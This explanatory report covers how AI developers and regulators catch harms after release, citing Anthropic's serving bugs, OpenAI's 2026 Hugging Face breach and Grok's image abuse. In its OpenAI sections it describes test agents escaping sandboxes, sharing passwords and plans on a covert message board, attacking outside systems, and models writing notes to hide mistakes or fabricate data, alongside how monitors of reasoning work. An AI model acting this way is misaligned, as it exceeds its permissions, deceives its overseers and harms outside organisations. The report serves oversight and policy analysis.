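- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which sometimes excluded the most probable word.

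Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and started deploying fixes on 2 September. On 12 September, Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had identified the causes. The last fix for the first bug reached Amazon's cloud service on 18 September, six weeks after the bug appeared.

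Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It says these evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect may also have been too small for a benchmark to detect. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, Claude normally gets 80% right, and a misdirected request lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the average score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone can move it by about 2.5 points.

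The errors were concentrated among some users, who could notice them even though the benchmark could not detect them. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misdirected. This figure is much larger than 0.8% because it is a share of users over several weeks, not a share of requests.

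Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. Clio's summaries would have been a poor substitute, because a summary such as "user asks for help with code" omits the stray character that reveals the bug. Anthropic lets authorised staff read conversations flagged for breaking its rules, but extending that access to every complaint about quality would expose many more people's conversations, often for trivial faults.

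After this episode, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It asked users to keep sending reports, which had helped isolate the bugs.

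### Turning complaints into evidence

A user who submits a report chooses to share that conversation, which avoids much of the conflict between protecting privacy and diagnosing problems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences, an administrator looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. Many complaint systems don't include the search for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards complaints to the banks, which must respond to each one, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement that came from patterns in the complaints.

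Dai and colleagues take as their model the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since some people would have fallen ill anyway. Reports for one vaccine become a warning sign when they exceed the usual rate. With the COVID-19 vaccines, doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was largely confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

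The same method could expose discrimination by a bank's lending software. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them belong to one group, and 100 applicants report unfair treatment. If reports were unrelated to group membership, about 10 should come from that group. If 30 do, the group's reporting rate is 3%, nearly four times the 0.78% rate for everyone else, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

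That ratio does not yet prove that the software treats the group worse, because its members may be more willing to complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which develops the method for fairness, handles this by assuming a limit on how much reporting behaviour can vary. If harmed members of the group are at most twice as likely to report as other harmed applicants, and all the reports are genuine, the group still suffers nearly twice the rate of harm. If they could be four times as likely, the ratio is no longer evidence of worse treatment. An administrator cannot check that limit from the reports alone, and would need to examine a sample of cases or survey people who did not report.

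Anthropic's bugs were a problem of this kind, except that the affected group was people whose requests had reached the wrong servers. Users could not know that, but the company could have attached the server and time to each report and compared rates. This might have exposed the first bug earlier, if enough people complained.

### Who does not report

People are more likely to complain publicly about faults that are easy to show. Dai and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's flattery affected users of every kind and made funny screenshots, so it spread on Twitter. Accounts of ChatGPT feeding people's delusions appeared on Reddit around the same time and reached national magazines, but they read as individual stories and did not bring as quick a response. A fault that affects only a small group and makes a dull post may get no attention.

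Social media can still give early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analysed a large Reddit forum and found that posts about therapy and personal attachment to ChatGPT began to increase much faster when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues say the pattern could have been detected almost as it happened, about 17 months before OpenAI published its figures on emotional attachment. But people who post on a forum are not a random sample of users, so the increase does not show how common attachment was or whether GPT-4o caused it.

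The hardest cases for any reporting system are the people in Anthropic's study who had adopted false beliefs and rated the conversation highly, because they have no complaint to make. Dai and colleagues would also let an administrator accept reports from friends and family, who may notice the change first. A relative could report that a chatbot has spent two weeks telling someone they are "chosen", but may not have the conversation to attach, and sharing it without the user's consent would raise the privacy problem again.

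How well the system works also depends heavily on who runs it. A developer knows how many people use its model and when the model changed, and can fix faults directly, but it can also ignore the reports. A government body or charity can apply legal or public pressure, but it lacks the developer's usage figures. A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing medical notes cannot change the tool, but it can warn its doctors and press the supplier. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

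## Harm before release and withdrawals after it: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The harms described so far came from products people could use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April.

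METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had argued earlier that a model can do harm before its public release. Staff start using a model and testers give it tools well before anyone decides whether to sell it, and if the main review comes just before launch, it comes after both.

The OpenAI case shows a problem with any review tied to a launch date. The model that caused most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have come up for a launch decision. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, but the copies under test ran without the product's safeguards. OpenAI was running the tests to work out which safeguards its products needed, so part of the review itself caused the harm.

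### What the tests assumed

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explaining what had gone wrong. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to stop their actions from affecting anything outside. Many had no internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and assumed it would contain the agents. But the service had flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents used them to get out.

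OpenAI also ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It had a good reason to leave out the filters that block hacking requests, because the tests measure how capable a model is and blocking the task would hide that. The same reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not affect the score. OpenAI has software that scans a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

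OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A good result on the same incident therefore shows little about how the monitors would handle a different one.

OpenAI also reports that the model's tendency to attack outside systems can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the commercial product's instructions and software. In its technical report, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no starting rate. If the starting rate were 10%, a hundredfold drop would still leave about one attack per thousand test runs.

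The tests also assumed that the agents worked separately, but the agents left notes for one another in the internal service, which they used as a message board to share answers, passwords and plans. This undermines the test results as well as security. The rule of 3/n, like most statistics on tests, treats each test as an independent trial. If one agent posts a solution and forty others copy it, the 41 successes contain little more information than one. OpenAI noted that such communication weakens the assumption of independence and can give an agent more computing power than testers intended, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*.

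Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. OpenAI had given the agents plenty of time to reason and no clear way to give up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

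OpenAI's review of the research model's training makes the breach look less like bad luck, although the company's technical report describes it as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The review found that certain kinds of complex cheating had become more common during a training run, as had the more serious forms of unauthorised sharing between agents. In some cases training had rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI could have measured the trend before the July tests began, but did so only afterwards.

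### Warnings before the breach

Staff and monitoring systems had noticed parts of the problem for weeks. The table follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The people who led the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
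| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the internal service | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and on 20 July connected them to the breach |

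The 27 June decision is the clearest case of an alert being overruled. The responders had found both the test and the message board two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's blog post leaves this alert out of its timeline.

Stopping that one test might not have prevented the breach. After the July rebuild, the agents found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and they might have done the same after a pause in June. A better response would have been to stop all of these tests until someone knew why agents in separate tests were communicating with each other. The team that had seen the same thing in May could have helped, but its information did not reach the right people in a form they understood.

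The alert of 19 July came only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. By then, the breach of Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

Outsiders have checked the agents' behaviour more thoroughly than OpenAI's decisions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Every missed warning before the breach falls outside those dates. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised OpenAI and validated key findings. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how it handled the alerts, though that account is unlikely to be wholly self-serving because it is so damaging to OpenAI.

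### The two employees

A month later the New York Times reported a more direct warning, in an article DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the breach, two employees told top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

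The Times saw the messages, so the warning is well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the word of the employees, who spoke anonymously. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He added that it was still improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster". In DT Next's account of the reply, he does not dispute the emails.

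This warning was much more specific than the one OpenAI had before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The employees named a particular gap, and in August OpenAI confirmed that its monitoring had not covered the tests in which the breach began. According to the employees, OpenAI set the warning aside because of a release schedule. So launch dates can weaken a review long before launch, even for tests on models that the company does not plan to sell.

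Outside researchers told the Times a similar story. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official channel and reached the right engineers only after he contacted people he knew there. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. A company that relies on such contacts will mainly receive reports from researchers who know someone on its staff.

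It is harder to say how much of the failure was specific to OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of its safety work, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems. OpenAI has the most known troubling incidents, but a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will have more known incidents than one that doesn't.

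### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped the main cybersecurity test on 20 July and blocked it from running again. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

Finding every copy took some effort. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work on that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down one more version, which had been receiving a little traffic. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it replaced a single default model for everyone in about a day. Inside a company, by contrast, many versions of a model may be running in different experiments, and staff have to keep track of them all.

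OpenAI then extended the pause to other models. It stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks in the case of Astra, its next flagship, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Sam Altman gave a broader reason than the breach. He said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to a report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

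Before work could resume, OpenAI required several changes:

- Isolation. High-risk workloads must run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not be enough to let an agent out.
- Monitoring. Software must watch the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For models of the Astra class this covers all other use with tools too.
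- Stopping. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- Authority. New rules are to set out who can stop a run and who can approve its return.

The 30-minute rule is the best of these. In June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. The breach unfolded over three days, so half an hour would have been quick enough. However, the rule applies only to alerts that the system ranks among the most severe, and somebody could still rank an unusual alert too low.

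OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the large training run, and it was running smaller experiments to get it. The August post sets no score or other measurable standard for that evidence. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The evidence may have been good, since staff had been working on the problem for weeks, but without a standard set in advance, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was sufficient.

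Less than a month later the new safeguards failed. OpenAI disclosed in September that its latest model had got past them and reached the internet, and a search of old records found further cases of unauthorised access that the company had missed. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. The Associated Press reported that the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, an even vaguer condition than the one in August.

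### Reviewing models that only staff use

In its August plan, OpenAI went beyond repairing one test environment and promised alignment tests throughout a model's life, including for models that only staff use and models whose outputs help train others. These tests would have covered the research model. OpenAI also promised thresholds for intervening during training, which would matter more, because the research model had already learned to cheat by the time of its July tests.

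Companies may also need to withdraw internal models before release. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for taking a misbehaving internal model offline while it built new safeguards. Outsiders knew of this because OpenAI chose to publish an account, and no customer would have noticed otherwise.

### A framework for owning up

Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on its models.

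Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been one of them, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports. The cases the public most needs to hear about may therefore take the longest to be published.

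OpenAI staff decide whether each case warrants publication, without a fixed trigger, and the company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The framework covers misbehaviour that does no measurable damage, and it allows publication before the company has found the cause or a remedy, which removes a common excuse for delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that European reporting deadlines concern serious harm and security breaches, and that those reports go to authorities.

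The targets would improve on the first six reports. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI published these cases between 38 and 114 days after finding them. Discovery also takes time. OpenAI took 22 days to find that a research model had written unrelated instructions into its own work summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer.

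Publication deadlines would not have helped the two employees who wrote to executives. They were complaining about missing oversight, not about something a model had done, and they wanted the company to change its tests. A disclosure framework gives employees a place to report what a model did, but it does not change who decides whether to delay a test or a launch.

### Six cases and no rate

OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often models misbehave. Each case was included because someone noticed it, flagged it and judged it worth publishing. To calculate a rate, a reader would also need to know how many tasks the company checked and how many faults its checks miss.

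Counting reports could even make the company with safer models look worse. Suppose one company's models misbehave 10,000 times and it detects 1% of the cases, while another's misbehave 1,000 times and it detects half. The second company has far safer models but finds 500 cases, while the first finds only 100. Similarly, if OpenAI reports fewer cases over the next year, its models may have improved or its staff may have stopped looking so hard.

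One of the six does contain a rate. Models on long tasks write summaries so they can resume the work later, and some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used these to tell themselves to hide mistakes. One agent that could not find historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, about an eighth of the rate.

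That measurement is useful, and more like it would be welcome, but it is a share of summaries in training, so it does not show how many users received invented figures. The drop could also be smaller than it looks if Astra hides its mistakes in ways the monitor is worse at recognising. OpenAI could check this by having people read a random sample of the summaries that the monitor passed.

### A suspension and a blocked release

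Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and then suspended it for about 18 days. It is unclear why, or what Anthropic reassessed before the model returned. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records that the US government intervened in the release of another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, that June over security concerns, but this does not establish that the two events are connected.

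OpenAI's decision to stop a release is better documented. On 28 September it said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, which had been due in October, because its researchers had raised security concerns. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised, the model sometimes did things in internal tests that its task did not authorise. The agents had done the same in July.

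A review blocked this release, and researchers' doubts outweighed a launch date. OpenAI had made the opposite choice in April 2025. But the available accounts don't include a score or a pass mark, so it is impossible to tell whether the model failed a formal blocking evaluation or whether executives weighed the results and became too worried to release it. The difference matters for the next model because a fixed threshold would still apply at a calmer time, whereas this decision came days after a second containment failure, when OpenAI's training was already on hold and the press was watching.

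The criterion was also narrow. A model that goes beyond its permissions can attack another company, and OpenAI had just seen the consequences. Harm to users has not had the same effect. OpenAI went ahead with its August update to ChatGPT's default model even though it did worse than the previous version in simulated conversations about self-harm.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra keeps it from customers, but does not by itself limit what staff may do with it. A model without customers can still cause harm, as the research model that broke into Hugging Face did.

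## What the law requires after release, and the case of Grok

OpenAI decided for itself what to publish about the Hugging Face breach and whether to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. By late 2026 the largest AI companies had less of that choice, because several laws required them to keep assessing their products after release. The most prominent test of those laws concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) that is also part of his social network, X.

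### The "edit image" button

In late December 2025, X added a button for editing pictures with Grok. According to TRT World, users soon complained that people were removing some or all of the clothing from photographs of women and children. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors and asked the media regulator, Arcom, to check whether X was complying with EU law.

Some of the statements that news outlets first quoted came from the chatbot, not a spokesperson. TRT World printed chatbot replies that included an admission of "isolated cases" involving minors in minimal clothing and a promise of urgent fixes. Nothing indicates that anyone at xAI approved these replies, or that the model had any data on how many images it had produced.

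The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated their number from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that the Grok account had posted on X over 11 days. It judged 101 of the sampled images to be sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The method does not support "at least", because the figure is a central estimate and the group could judge ages only from the pictures. The true total could also be higher, since the sample left out images made in the separate Grok app.

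Either way, this harm was frequent and appeared quickly. At a rate of one image in 200, about 600 requests typical of real use would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one such picture, by the rule of 3/n. The misuse was also easy to foresee, because software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. A short trial with realistic requests should have been enough to find the problem.

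The company restricted the feature in steps. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, but did not limit what they could make. Within a week it announced that nobody could use the Grok account to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. xAI put a similar block on the separate app. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters still found Grok generating sexualised images, even when the user stated that the person shown had not consented.

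### What X had to assess

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their service at least once a year and before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to minors and harm to users' mental well-being. A company that finds one must take reasonable measures to reduce it.

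The duty therefore covers review before release and reassessment afterwards. It applies to a service and its "related systems", so a company cannot meet it by testing only the model.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met this duty for Grok. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) focuses on whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including those of gender-based violence and harm to well-being, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report on Grok's features before deploying them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening an investigation does not prejudge its outcome.

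By then X had produced written assessments, which Vergnolle, a legal scholar, reviewed for a forthcoming study. None of X's three annual reports mentions Grok as a risk. In one, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concludes that it has the risk under control, and rates the material's spread as low. The reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and who can open an account, so they contain little about children who appear in other people's pictures.

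After examining how the companies and their software are connected, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that the DSA covers it in either case. She therefore rejects the argument X might make that Grok is a separate product. Her reading seems right for the version that posts replies on X, since people use it without leaving the platform.

If the Commission's suspicion about the missing report is correct, X skipped a required stage, much as Microsoft reportedly did in India. The annual reports would be a different kind of failure, in which the company did the assessment but left the product that later caused the harm off its list of things to assess. An outside auditor who works from that list can easily miss the product too.

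Much may depend on the meaning of "critical", which the DSA does not define with a number. Grok could already make images, so X could describe the button as a small addition. The Commission has asked more broadly about Grok's "functionalities" on X. That seems wise, because a company could otherwise release a risky product in small steps, none of them critical compared with the one before. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had the same weakness, because they compared a new version with the previous one.

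### The two investigations in late 2026

The EU investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. If the EU finds against X, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation in January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) reported in October that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. It had been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how moderators dealt with the reports. If Ofcom finds grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it must first issue a provisional view and let X respond, so a final decision was not imminent.

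The British law also has a gap, because it covers chatbots only in part. Ofcom could investigate images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, where it relied on persuasion instead. After talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI blocked British users from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator, and stopped companion chatbots such as "Ani" from holding sexually explicit conversations with them.

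Investigations can get results before a verdict. While collecting evidence, Ofcom found that accounts that had not passed an age check could still see some pornography on X. X corrected this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case. But the process is too slow for the people in the pictures. After most of a year, neither regulator had reached even a provisional conclusion on Grok, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in under a week.

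Ofcom has since asked a similar question of Meta, opening an investigation on 6 October into whether the company had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it.

### Duties on models

The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as the services built on them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and must report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can rely on the Code to show compliance with the Act. xAI signed its chapter on safety and security.

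Under the Code, a developer writes a model report before putting a model on the EU market, setting out the risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. The developer then monitors the model in use and updates the report when it has reason to think this explanation no longer holds. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months.

Updating the report comes close to a true second judgement, because the first report records what the developer believed and each update has to revisit it. Outsiders may learn little from these reports, because the full versions go to the Commission's AI Office and the Code calls for a public summary only where one would help to assess or reduce a risk.

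The Code's deadlines for a first report of a serious incident depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers will have to monitor these systems for as long as they are in use and report serious incidents. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, expected these duties to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules for most such systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The delay affects hiring software, whose bias does more harm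 as more employers adopt the same model.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. That provision is unusual because it covers systems that have not been released to customers, like the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

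New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows the Californian law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours.

| Law | Assessment before release | Reassessment afterwards | Incident reporting | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Before features likely to have a critical impact | At least yearly | No general duty | Yearly |
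| UK Online Safety Act | Before any significant change to the service | Company must keep its assessment up to date | No general duty | Not routine |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models (under the Code) | Model report | Monitoring, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models | First report within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Conformity assessment | Continuous monitoring | Usually within 15 days | For some systems |
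| California SB 53 | Public report by the time of release | Yearly review of the framework; regular summaries on internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours | Not required |

### Severe incidents and slow harm

A developer could comply with most of the laws in this table without studying how its product affects ordinary users, because the laws differ greatly in what they count as harm.

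California's law is the narrowest. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have fallen far short of that threshold, and based on the reported damage, the Hugging Face breach would not have met it either. The breach might have been reportable only under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

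The AI Act is broader. Its definition of a serious incident includes a single death and breaches of fundamental rights, and the Code lists harmful manipulation as one of the four risks every signatory must assess. A suicide in the EU after long conversations with a chatbot could therefore trigger the ten-day reporting deadline. Emotional dependence across many users probably could not, because there is no single incident to report.

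These laws mostly deal with disasters and leave gradual social effects to the DSA, as critics often complain. The AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems will be an exception once it applies, but only for listed uses such as hiring.

The DSA covers harm that builds up slowly, and the Commission has begun to apply it to such harm. In November 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how its "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes". For example, someone who watches a few videos about weight loss gets more of them, and repeated exposure may worsen body dissatisfaction or an existing eating disorder. The Commission objected that the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their explicit requests to see less, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. It suggested that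 TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly.

OpenAI employees described a similar problem at ChatGPT, where a flattering model won its A/B test partly because users returned more often. If the Commission confirms its view of TikTok, it could ask OpenAI whether the company has assessed the risk of choosing models by how often users return.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the risks it must assess include those to users' mental well-being,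 according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

But people in distress mostly use the chat, and the designation is based on search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that a conversation need not involve the web. They see a case for treating the chat as a "related system", which would bring it into the assessment. However, they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. If OpenAI successfully argued that the chat falls outside the designation, it could report thoroughly on how ChatGPT picks its sources and say little about the conversations in the lawsuits.

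Even a broad reading would leave gaps. Claude is not designated under the DSA, which covers Grok only through X. The DSA's list of systemic risks does not include employment, and none of the other laws in the table requires developers to study their models' effects on jobs in general.

### What developers object to

Developers complain first about cost. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who favour stronger oversight, accept that good governance is expensive at the start and can delay a launch. They add that companies don't recover the expense in the market, because buyers can't tell a careful company from one that only advertises that it is careful. Overlapping laws increase the burden. The DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act's, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, so a company like OpenAI has to work out where the two agree and where they may conflict.

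The cost argument is weak for the largest companies. The DSA's extra duties start at 45 million users and California's main ones at $500 million in revenue, and companies of that size already collect the data. Analysing it can be cheap, as Anthropic's Clio tool showed. Staff and legal advice cost more, but still little compared with training a leading model. A smaller company that builds a high-risk hiring tool has a stronger argument about cost.

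Confidentiality is a more serious concern, and one reason companies seldom publish impact studies voluntarily. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a company may suffer more damage from a risk it recorded and did not fix than from one it never acknowledged, and that a rival that keeps quiet avoids that extra damage.

That imbalance is a good argument for making assessment compulsory, since a company gains less by staying silent when the law requires its rivals to report too. The DSA also gives companies some protection by letting them remove confidential information from the public version of a report, as long as the Commission gets the whole text. Even when assessment is compulsory, a company that fears its own findings can define the risk narrowly and may then find little, as X's reports on child protection show.

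None of these laws requires proof of what caused a harm, so they can apply even if the third objection is right that nobody can prove it. OpenAI has made that point about distress among ChatGPT users. The DSA requires a company to assess a risk, and the Code's deadline for reporting a death applies once the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed. The reporting of drug side effects works on the same principle, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite that system and accident reporting in aviation as examples of what AI still lacks.

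Uncertainty about causes is a stronger argument against penalties than against assessment. A regulator can fairly fine a company for failing to assess its model's impact, but it is harder to justify fining one that did the assessment, found an ambiguous pattern and chose a reasonable response that did not work. Regulators also have no settled method for judging an assessment, because most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

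Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose adding independent certification based on what happens to people who use a product, as well as on a model's test scores. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% expected companies with stronger practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and records investors' beliefs rather than their returns. Certification would also require someone to measure the outcomes first, which is already a problem for regulators.

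### Enforcement so far

Of these EU laws on AI and large platforms, the DSA has the longest record, and that record suggests that a company can reassess a risk every year without doing much about it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports evidence that the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, similarly found no substantive progress between several platforms' first and second reports on elections and public debate.

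The Commission has rarely imposed fines. Since April 2023 it has opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. It has fined three companies a total of €870 million: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. The fine on X came before the Grok investigation and concerned other matters, including its paid blue ticks.

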